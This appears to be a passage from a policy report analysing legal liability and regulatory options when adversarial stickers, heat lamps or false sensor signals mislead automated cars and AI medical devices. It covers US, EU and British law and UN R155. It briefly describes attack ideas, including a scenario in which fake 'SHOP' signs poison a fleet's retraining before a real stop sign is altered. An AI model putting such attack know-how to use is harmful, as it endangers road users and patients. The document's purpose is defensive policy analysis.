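The most useful recent case is about car theft. Kia and Hyundai built millions of cars between 2011 and 2021 without immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key. In Ohio, teenagers stole two of these cars and crashed them, killing Matthew Moshi and severely injuring Donald Strench. A trial court dismissed the suits against the manufacturers, but in *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc* (2025) the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the design-defect claims by two votes to one.

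The majority judged foreseeability from the position of a manufacturer, which has to be an expert on its own product. Claimants can therefore use research literature, industry knowledge and statistics to show what the company should have known. By this reasoning, published attacks count against the carmaker. Researchers have described attacks that use stickers on stop signs since 2017, and the US regulator's voluntary cybersecurity practices mention altered road signs. A new pattern wouldn't necessarily protect the manufacturer, because under Ohio law it can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the accident would happen.

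One company has had a more direct warning, because Wang and colleagues told it that their attacks had worked on its car.

But the comparison with theft has limits. When the US government adopted its anti-theft standard in 1968, it cited evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars had been in accidents. No comparable figure exists for altered signs. Winkelman and colleagues expect courts to pay close attention to whether anyone had exploited a weakness before and whether this was known. So far, only researchers are known to have used computed stickers against cars.

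The date of the research also matters. The Sixth Circuit gave no weight to viral videos on how to steal a Kia, because they appeared years after the companies had built the cars. Similarly, a paper from 2026 is weak evidence of what a company should have known when it designed a 2023 model. It could still support a claim that the company should have warned owners after the sale, a duty many states recognise.

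The research shows that the manufacturer could have known about the risk, but not that the risk was large. In a state that follows the Ohio approach, a judge would probably let a jury decide whether the sticker was foreseeable. The cyclist may find it harder to prove that a better design was worth its cost, because no defence against stickers has a record of low cost and wide use comparable to that of immobilisers. Immobilisers cost about $170 per car, and by 2015 other manufacturers were fitting them to 96% of their cars, compared with 26% for Kia and Hyundai.

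### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

The manufacturer would also argue that the stranger's crime, rather than the car's design, caused the injury. Under the rule the Sixth Circuit applied, a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The court gave the example of an elevator manufacturer, which may be liable even if a vandal tampered with the elevator.

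Under this rule, causation depends heavily on which hazards the manufacturer had to guard against. If the car is defective because it can't cope with altered signs, a person altering a sign is one of those hazards.

The dissenting judge, Eric Murphy, relied on two older cases in which Ohio's highest court held that owners who had left their keys in the car were not liable for the thief's careless driving. Murphy saw this as a policy choice that didn't depend on what the owner could foresee, and he thought a federal court shouldn't expand liability under state law. The majority replied that a car owner is in a very different position from a company that sells millions of cars.

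Other courts may side with Murphy. Stites & Harbison's *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars* notes that the ruling interprets Ohio's product liability statute. The Products Liability Law Reporter describes a 2024 Missouri case in which thieves attracted by a Hyundai's weak security shot the claimant. The court dismissed the claim because the shooting was an independent crime.

New York's highest court had a chance to decide whether carmakers owed cities a duty to install anti-theft devices, a question the law firm Dechert called novel. The case settled in April 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber had urged the court not to base such a duty on foreseeability alone.

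The cyclist's case is more direct than these because the sticker makes the car run the sign without any further decision by a criminal, whereas the thieves still had to drive badly or fire a gun. But the stranger may have meant to injure someone, and a court may be more willing to blame a person who acted deliberately than a careless teenager.

### How much the manufacturer would pay

The closest real case is a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that involved no attacker. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran a stop sign and a flashing red light while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked SUV at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company has to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200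 million in punitive damages.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that one of the claimants' main arguments was that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. The article adds that in most states, a driver as much at fault as this one would have collected nothing from Tesla. The cyclist avoids this problem because, like the Florida victims, the cyclist is a bystander.

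Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) asks the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". No standard feature protects cars from stickers, so a ruling for Tesla on this point could also help the manufacturer in the cyclist's case. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, reviewed earlier vehicle cases and concluded that manufacturers were right to worry about liability for automated cars. The size of the Tesla verdict supports their conclusion, although most of the award is punitive damages and the appeal could reduce it.

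An ADS has no human driver to share the blame, but a jury could assign much of it to the stranger. Suppose the cyclist's losses are $1 million and the jury finds the stranger 80% responsible and the manufacturer 20%. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the cyclist gets $200,000 from the manufacturer and probably nothing from the stranger. In a state where the manufacturer is liable for the whole loss, the cyclist gets $1 million. States also differ on whether a jury can assign a share to someone who acted deliberately or has not been identified.

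Under these rules, a picture of the sticker could shift much of the blame from the manufacturer to someone else, so the manufacturer has a reason to keep it. But the cyclist can't rely on the manufacturer to produce every useful record. In the Florida case, according to Electrek, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist, and the judge sanctioned the company.

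The cyclist might also sue the city that maintains the sign. Winkelman and colleagues note that government agencies often have immunity, but that it may not cover routine tasks such as road maintenance. A city that left a sticker in place for months after someone reported it would be in a weaker position than one that never knew about it. The car's owner could also be liable, for instance if they refused a security update that would have prevented the crash.

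### The Jeep recall and claims without an injury

A recall can address the weakness before anyone gets hurt, and the manufacturer must provide the remedy free of charge. But a recall doesn't compensate the cyclist.

Federal regulators found that the software update issued in the 2015 Jeep recall had removed the vulnerability. Four owners sued anyway, on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased a 2013–2015 Chrysler vehicle with the same entertainment system as the hacked Jeep. They argued that they had paid too much for cars with a hidden security flaw.

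The owners lost because they didn't prove an injury, and a federal court can't hear such a claim without that proof. Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) reports that no one had hacked any vehicle other than the one in the demonstration, and that the owners offered no evidence that they had overpaid. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022) notes that they had failed to produce this evidence even after discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents.

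Owners who learn from a research paper that a sticker can fool their car would face the same obstacle. They might overcome it with market data showing that such cars sell for less. The cyclist has a physical injury and doesn't face this obstacle.

### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It originally applied to products placed on the market "after" 9 December, while the old directive covered only those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December", as the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) had set out.

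Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive at first, but a software update that substantially modifies a car can count as placing a new product on the market, which may bring the car under the new rules. The deadline for member states to write the new directive into national law is also 9 December.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". The preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024) confirms that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. The public is entitled to expect an automated car to stop at a legible sign, so the cyclist doesn't need to prove that the sticker exploited such a vulnerability.

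The cyclist still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but Article 10 provides several presumptions that could help:

- If the car breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. According to the preamble, this includes a car without the data recording that the law requires.
- If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court also presumes a defect.
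- An "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use has the same effect. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. Running a stop sign looks like an obvious malfunction, though the manufacturer could argue that the car worked normally and the sign was at fault.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the cyclist may only have to show that a defect is likely. The cyclist doesn't have to explain how the neural network works.

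The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

Article 13 contains the biggest difference from American law. If a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability "is not reduced or disallowed" because of the third party. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The cyclist would therefore recover the full €1 million in losses from the manufacturer, even if a court thought the stranger 80% to blame. The manufacturer could try to recover money from the stranger under national law. The cyclist's own carelessness can still reduce the payment.

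This rule applies only if the car was defective. The manufacturer's best argument is therefore that no one is entitled to expect a car to withstand every adversarial pattern. A court might accept this argument for an elaborate attack that also confused human drivers, but it is less convincing for a small sticker that people barely notice.

### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer avoids liability under Article 11 if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company's own engineers knew. A manufacturer could hardly use this defence for stickers on stop signs after years of published research, but it might succeed for an attack on a sensor that no one had studied.

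Knowledge gained after the sale also counts while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can send updates to its cars keeps that control. If researchers publish a new attack in 2028, such a company can't defend itself merely by showing that no one knew of the attack when it sold the car in 2027. The directive doesn't require companies to provide updates, but a company can be liable if it fails to supply one that the car needs to stay safe.

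The defence covers defects that no one could discover, but not known defects that no one could fix. Researchers know that stickers can fool neural networks but have no complete remedy. A manufacturer would therefore have to argue that the car was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Member states can also keep existing rules that remove the defence for all products, or introduce new rules that remove it for particular kinds of product. The outcome could therefore depend on where the crash happened.

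### The insurer pays first in Great Britain

British law makes the cyclist's claim easier. Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist doesn't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was negligent. If the vehicle is uninsured, the owner is generally liable instead.

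The 2018 Act includes accidents "partly caused by an automated vehicle", so an insurer can't avoid liability by showing that the sticker was also a cause. Under section 3, the insurer can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame, but it can't reduce it for the stranger's share of the blame.

The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable, including the manufacturer, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*. Difficult questions about defects and foreseeability remain, but they fall to an insurer with lawyers and technical experts rather than to the injured person. An insurer that sees several similar crashes is also more likely to notice a pattern.

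The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this scheme and connects it to the new authorisation system. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that the Law Commission had recommended applying the civil liability rules to any vehicle authorised as self-driving while it uses its self-driving features. The 2024 Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself.

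| | Does the cyclist have to prove a defect? | Can the stranger's crime reduce the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, for a product liability claim | Yes, in many states |
| European Union | Yes, but presumptions can help | No |
| Great Britain, claim against the insurer | No | No |

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Winkelman and colleagues warn that insurers may be unable to cover a very large cyberattack, and suggest that policymakers consider a government backstop. Sticker attacks pose less of this risk, though if thousands of people printed the same pattern, one insurer could still face many similar claims.

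### Medical devices and pre-emption

Under a doctrine called pre-emption, US federal law can block an injured person's claim over a medical device altogether. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), Charles Riegel sued after a catheter burst in his artery during a heart procedure. A 1976 law bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the law also barred Riegel's state-law claims, because the catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest type of review.

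The rule is different for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one. Most AI devices reach the market this way. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over the design of such a device because the FDA had not set specific requirements for it.

Implanted defibrillators need premarket approval, so a patient harmed by an attacker's false radio signals probably couldn't sue over the design of the device's wires. But infusion pumps generally go through the 510(k) route, so a patient who received too much medicine because someone shone infrared light at the pump's sensor could argue that the pump needed a better sensor.

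*Riegel* allows "parallel" claims, in which state law imposes the same duty as a federal requirement. A patient could argue that the manufacturer departed from the approved design. A patient might also have a claim if the manufacturer failed to issue a security update required by section 524B, the federal law on device cybersecurity, and state law contained a matching duty. The patient would have to show that the weakness counted as a cybersecurity vulnerability.

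Patients' claims against device manufacturers are difficult to frame. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected claims that a company had misled the FDA, because policing such fraud is the FDA's job. A patient must therefore show that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and that the same conduct was also wrong under ordinary state law. Pre-emption doesn't protect negligent hospitals or doctors.

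The European directive has no similar exemption for approved devices. According to its preamble, life-sustaining devices should be especially safe, and a court could find a device defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could matter for AI devices, since every copy of a software version has the same weaknesses.

### How a new standard would change the cyclist's case

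If a binding standard covered altered signs, the cyclist could rely on a breach of it. In the EU, the breach would create a presumption of defect. In the United States, many courts treat violating a safety rule as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of accident. How easily a breach can be proved depends heavily on the standard's wording. If a car has to stop at 95% of altered signs in a specified test and stops at only 80%, the breach is easy to prove. It is much harder to prove that a manufacturer's measures were not "proportionate", as R155 requires, or that a medical device lacks the "appropriate" robustness that the AI Act will require from August 2028.

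A standard can also help claimants when the manufacturer has complied with it. In *Moshi*, the claimants used the stated purpose of the federal anti-theft standard to argue that Kia and Hyundai should have foreseen crashes involving stolen cars. A new standard that named altered signs would make it very hard for a carmaker to call them unforeseeable. Even the voluntary practices could be evidence, though weaker.

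Manufacturers would gain some protection from a test that their cars passed. How much depends on the country and even the state:

| Where | What passing a mandatory test would do for a carmaker |
|---|---|
| Most US states | Provide evidence that the design was reasonable, but no complete defence |
| Texas | Create a presumption in the manufacturer's favour if the federal standard covered the risk that caused the harm |
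| European Union | Count as one circumstance in deciding whether the car was defective |
| Great Britain | Make no difference to the cyclist's claim against the insurer, but possibly help the manufacturer when the insurer sues |

Under US vehicle safety law, complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability under common law, but the standard can still pre-empt some claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a car without an airbag because the regulator had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety systems. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a type of seat belt because giving manufacturers a choice of seat belt had not been an important aim of the regulation. A US rule that let manufacturers choose between maps and extra sensors could therefore block a claim that a car should have had both. The regulator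 could reduce this risk by stating that the rule is only a minimum.

In the EU, a manufacturer has a complete defence only if complying with the law caused the defect. For example, the manufacturer could use this defence if a car missed an altered stop sign because a regulation required cars to rely on the camera even when a stored map showed a different sign. It could not use the defence just because the car had passed a test that was too easy.

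A standard based on documents would also affect liability, because the cyclist's lawyers could ask for the manufacturer's risk assessment. If the assessment rated stickers as a high risk and the manufacturer took no countermeasure, it would be damaging evidence and could lead to punitive damages in the United States. A careful assessment that gave reasons for accepting the risk would help the manufacturer. Some manufacturers might respond by writing less down. This is risky in the EU, where a court can order a defendant to compile evidence from the information it has and presume a defect if it refuses.

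## Which changes to the standards are on offer, and how do they compare?

A court can decide who pays only after someone gets hurt. Regulators who want to act earlier have six main options, and they can combine several of them:

- leave the general duties as they are
- name physical adversarial attacks in threat lists and guidance
- require manufacturers to document how they tested against such attacks
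- set a pass/fail test
- rely on incident reports, updates and recalls
- protect the surroundings through better signs, digital maps and criminal penalties

Few of the organisations involved have taken a position on adversarial patterns in particular. Most support a general approach to vehicle rules, which would also affect how regulators treat these attacks.

### Keep the general duties

The current duties require a manufacturer to deal with every relevant risk in whatever way suits its product, so the rules don't have to be amended each time researchers find a new way to mislead a sensor. CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, likes this approach, and its *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the new UN rules on automated driving as outcome-oriented and "strictly technology-neutral".

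Regulators also have more urgent security problems. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), through which EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity, counts high-risk suppliers among the top risks for connected and automated vehicles. A government could press such a supplier to hide malicious code in an update, and the code would bypass many of the controls that type approval requires. One update could affect a whole fleet, while a sticker affects only the cars that pass it. No one is known to have used a computed pattern maliciously against a car in ordinary traffic, so regulators could reasonably spend their time on other problems.

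But general duties work only if someone applies them to specific threats, and a manufacturer can currently leave altered signs out of both its safety and its security analysis. *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao's master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, finds that R155, the UN rules on automated lane keeping, ISO/SAE 21434 and the EU rules on fully automated vehicles do not adequately address attacks on perception.

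Gao's reading of the rules is stronger evidence for this than the experiments are. In digital images, two patches placed at random on each sign led to errors in 20% of a research detector's results, but Gao didn't test a production car.

Supporters of the current rules could reply that authorities don't need new text, because they can already ask which file covers altered signs and agree on a common interpretation if the answers differ. But this depends on at least one authority raising the question.

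### Name the attacks in threat lists and guidance

If Annex 5 of R155 listed altered signs and false sensor signals, a manufacturer could no longer leave them out of its assessment. This would add little more than an entry to each file. Gao asks for specific provisions in R155 and a broader risk analysis in ISO/SAE 21434. NHTSA, the US regulator, already names altered signs in its voluntary practices but leaves manufacturers to determine "whether and, if so, how" to apply them.

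A dispute over satellite navigation shows how much influence a listed example can have. Annex 5 matches threats with countermeasures, and one entry covers false messages, including false satellite-navigation signals. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that SAE International, an engineering association that writes many vehicle standards, formally asked in July 2022 for that entry's countermeasure to be clarified. The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles passed the request to its cybersecurity group, along with comments from CLEPA and the carmakers' international association, OICA.

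SAE's expert raised the matter again in January 2023, warning that the annex could restrict design, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). The expert said that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence against false satellite signals, but that manufacturers had not yet deployed it widely. The UK's expert replied that R155 didn't mandate any technology. SAE's expert accepted this but said that an example could become a requirement in practice, and that this had already happened to one supplier.

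The UN did revise the spoofing examples that year, but the revision came from a draft by its own cybersecurity group, dated 6 January 2023, and was not a response to SAE. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the update replaced an outdated name for the radio link between vehicles. It also replaced the example of platooning, in which vehicles travel in a close convoy, with more common uses of that link.

The working party approved this update at the same January session but postponed SAE's request until May, and the May agenda published by UNECE (2023) still listed it. In June the UN's vehicle forum adopted the update by 35 votes to none, and it took effect on 5 January 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The satellite-navigation example is still in the annex.

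Even this uncontroversial edit took a year, including the six-month objection period that applies to amendments as well as new regulations (European Commission, 2025).

SAE's experience supports naming the attacks, since suppliers evidently pay attention to the examples. But it also suggests that listing a countermeasure next to each threat is risky. If the annex listed stored maps as the countermeasure to altered signs, companies whose cars work without detailed maps would come under pressure to add them. The annex could avoid this by describing a result instead, such as the car stopping at an altered stop sign that people can still read.

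The latest proposal for Annex 5 concerns a different threat. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025) notes that the UK identified two gaps in R155 in September 2025, one on software development and one on fleet operators. In April 2026 the UK proposed new entries on operators. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) lists false messages, code injection, denial of service, viruses and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker pretends to be many senders.

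According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the UK's presentation, the reason for the proposal is that R155 makes manufacturers manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer. If someone hacked the operator, its computers could send the cars unauthorised requests. The proposal doesn't mention altered signs or adversarial patterns.

The cybersecurity group decided in June that the proposal needed more work and didn't discuss it in September, according to minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The group has invited members to consider a general update of the annex, which is a better opportunity to add altered signs. It may not see this as its job, though. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA* records that in 2023 the group's terms of reference left out AI because it had found no AI-specific work to do. The draft terms for the period to November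 2029 don't appear to mention AI either.

Countries that apply UN vehicle rules have also warned against relying too much on the annex. Participants in a 2022 workshop concluded that R155 worked mainly through the manufacturer's own risk analysis. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, they feared that the regulation would become less effective if Annex 5 became a checklist. A company might then check for attacks that use stickers without considering attacks that use heat lamps.

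This is a good reason to keep the entry broad. It could cover any change to the scene or to a sensor's signal that misleads the vehicle, with stickers and laser pulses as examples. Manufacturers would still have to consider other relevant risks. A manufacturer could name the threat and dismiss it in one sentence, but would have to give a reason that an authority could challenge.

### Require a documented evaluation

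Standards could require a manufacturer to state its threat model, attack its own product and put the results in the safety case or premarket file. Gao proposes that carmakers evaluate adversarial robustness in depth before they apply for type approval.

The fullest official support comes from *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Hamon and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Joint Research Centre. The report recommends assessing the robustness of AI components throughout their life, because each update can change how a model behaves. It also suggests considering penetration tests designed for AI.

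Extensive documentation doesn't prove that anyone tried hard to break the product. Dede and colleagues describe a shortage in the car industry of people who understand AI security, and approval authorities have to recruit from the same small group. A reviewer can still check the effort that went into a test without repeating it, for example by asking who chose the testers and how much time they had.

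The evaluation cost per unit depends on how many units the company sells. If two specialists each work for four weeks at $10,000 a week, the evaluation costs $80,000. That adds 80 cents per car for a model that sells 100,000 units, but $400 per device for a diagnostic device that sells 200. Retesting after updates would add to these figures. A rule could therefore let small manufacturers share an evaluation when they use the same camera or model, as long as each one also tests its complete product.

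Another obstacle is that the authority approving a car may not have audited the manufacturer's cybersecurity processes. Germany reported problems in one case where two authorities had divided the work. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority should audit the processes and approve the car.

OICA and CLEPA oppose this because it could require several approvals of the same management system and more administrative work. They would instead let the second authority ask for more information and refuse approval if it didn't get enough. The group discussed the question in September but reached no consensus. For adversarial evaluations, the industry's version could work just as well, provided the second authority knows what to ask for.

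Writing the requirement into R185, the new UN regulation on automated driving, would take several years. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029. If the remaining steps took as long as in 2023, the last changes would take effect in about January 2030. Authorities can ask for such an evaluation sooner by treating it as evidence for the safety case.

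### Set a pass/fail test

With a fixed test, the result would no longer depend on how the manufacturer rated its own risk. Every car would face the same altered signs, buyers could compare the scores, and US carmakers could certify their own vehicles. None of the UN submissions described here includes a proposal for such a test. Researchers have come closest, with Hamon and Junklewitz's call for shared benchmarks and the German audit project's trial pass mark of 90%.

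The main objection is still that manufacturers could train their networks on the test's patterns. The test would also fit badly into R155, which, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, differs from conventional regulations in relying on audits. Suppliers who want technology-neutral rules would object that a test of how well the camera reads altered signs could fail a car that uses a map to stop safely.

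A test that feeds false data to one sensor would avoid most of these problems. Manufacturers couldn't pass by preparing the car for a few known patterns, because the tester could change the false data each time. Regulators could add the test to a conventional performance standard, such as the US one on emergency braking. A car that passed could still be vulnerable to an attack that fools several sensors at once.

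### Rely on reports, updates and recalls

Nobody knows how often people will try these attacks, and of the six options, only incident reports would directly help to find out. They would also let regulators respond to what attackers do instead of guessing in advance.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs world motor sport, supports this approach for automated driving in general. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as a starting point. The FIA wants regulators to monitor real-world performance closely and change the rules as evidence accumulates.

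Dede and colleagues recommend mandatory standards for reporting AI security incidents, along with records that let investigators reconstruct how a car reached a decision. Their definition of an AI incident covers dangerous behaviour whether an attack or an ordinary failure caused it, so a company would have to report that its car ran a stop sign without first establishing why.

A proposed change to the draft guidance on automated driving would be less helpful. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it would widen the reportable cases from a compromised electronic control unit to any identified cybersecurity threat to one. Even the wider version concerns the car's computers, so a company might not report an attack that uses a sticker.

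The obvious drawback is that someone may have to be injured before anything changes. Updates also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. In May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what should happen to vehicles whose manufacturer has closed and can't meet its post-sale duties.

An attacker could exploit the update process. Dede and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which the attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop and report an anomaly, and the company's staff teach the system to ignore such signs. The attacker then alters a real stop sign to match. Companies would therefore need to check reports from the road before training on them.

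If companies also reported near misses, regulators could learn of an attack before it caused a crash. A car with a map could save an image whenever its camera detected no sign where the map showed one. If a fleet passed a million stop signs a day and this happened at one in 10,000, staff would have 100 images a day to review. Most would probably show a branch, a parked lorry or a missing sign, which are also useful to know about, but a patch that made the camera miss a sign would show up too.

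### Protect the surroundings

Changing the surroundings could protect every brand of car at once, including cars already on the road. Dede and colleagues include two such measures among the countermeasures for their altered-sign scenario: comparing the sign with a digital map and sending sign information to the car by radio. They also expect that road authorities could restore the sign within hours of someone noticing the alteration.

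Sign authentication has been listed as an unsolved problem. A sign could carry a code that proves it is genuine, so a car could ignore a stop sign on a poster or T-shirt. But if a patch hides a real sign from the car, the car may never check for a code. Maps and radio messages help in that case, though they also need protection against false data.

Better signs would be expensive for road authorities, while much of the benefit would go to companies that sell automated cars. They also wouldn't help a car detect a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt or protect a thermal camera from a heat lamp. Under a cheaper version, authorities would only need to publish sign changes promptly in a standard format, and the companies would keep their maps up to date.

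Criminal penalties cost less, and many countries already have them. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with traffic signs when this would obviously be dangerous, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Most people wouldn't see the danger in a small sticker, but the Act also takes into account what the accused knew, and someone who had computed the pattern to fool cars could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

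Penalties deter only people who expect to be caught, and a patch keeps working after the person who put it up has left. A new offence would also need an exception for researchers who test attacks safely, because regulators depend on their results.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost | Speed | Resistance to gaming | Fit to cars | Fit to medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep general duties | No new cost | Immediate | Low, since the manufacturer decides what is relevant | Depends on which authority reads the file | Depends on what the reviewer asks |
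| Name the attacks | Low | About a year for a simple UN amendment | Low to medium, since a company can list a threat and dismiss it | Good | Good, if the list includes patients and staff as attackers |
| Documented evaluation | Medium, and high per unit for small products | Authorities can ask now; changes to R185 could take until about 2030 | Medium, or higher with independent testers | Good under type approval, harder under self-certification | Good, since reviewers already read test results |
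| Pass/fail test | High to develop, lower for each product | Slow | Low for known patterns, higher for false sensor data | Good for testing what happens when one sensor is wrong | Good for common marks such as surgical ink |
| Reports, updates and recalls | Medium, mostly for storing and reviewing images | Reporting can start soon, but fixes come after the problem | Medium, since the company controls most of the data | Good for connected fleets | Weaker for devices that stay offline |
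| Protect the surroundings | Low for penalties, high for new signs | Fast for penalties, slow for signs | Medium, since attackers can choose other targets | Helps with signs and road markings only | Good in clinics, poor at home |

### Where cars and medical devices should differ

The two sectors need different threat models because the person best placed to mislead a diagnostic device is often its user. A threat list for medicine should therefore name patients and clinicians. Otherwise, a manufacturer could copy the usual language about unauthorised access and miss insurance fraud by people with authorised access.

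A fixed test makes more sense in medicine than for cars, at least for routine marks such as surgical ink. A laboratory can photograph the same mole with and without ink in minutes, whereas each run towards a stop sign needs a track and a car. A regulator could require manufacturers to publish their products' false-alarm rates with and without ink. The equivalent test for cars would use graffiti and dirt, leaving the computed patterns to expert testers.

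The required response to a suspicious input should differ as well. A device can refuse to give a result and prompt for another photograph, so a rule could require that option and a count of how often the device uses it. A car has to keep driving safely while it identifies the problem, so the test with one false sensor is more important for cars.

Clinics can also change the surroundings almost for free, by photographing a mole before anyone draws on it. This protects against honest mistakes but not against a clinic that wants a false result. Laboratory reports could help detect such fraud, because pathologists usually examine the moles a clinic removes after its device rates them as dangerous. An unusual number of harmless ones would point to either a faulty device or fraud. Missed cancers are harder to find this way because nobody removes the mole.

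Finally, written rules matter more for cars under the UN system than for medical devices in the United States. Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could seek approval from whichever authority examines sticker attacks least closely. The FDA can ask every applicant the same question about such attacks without amending a treaty. The EU's medical device system is closer to the UN vehicle system because manufacturers choose among many notified bodies. It would also benefit from common written rules.
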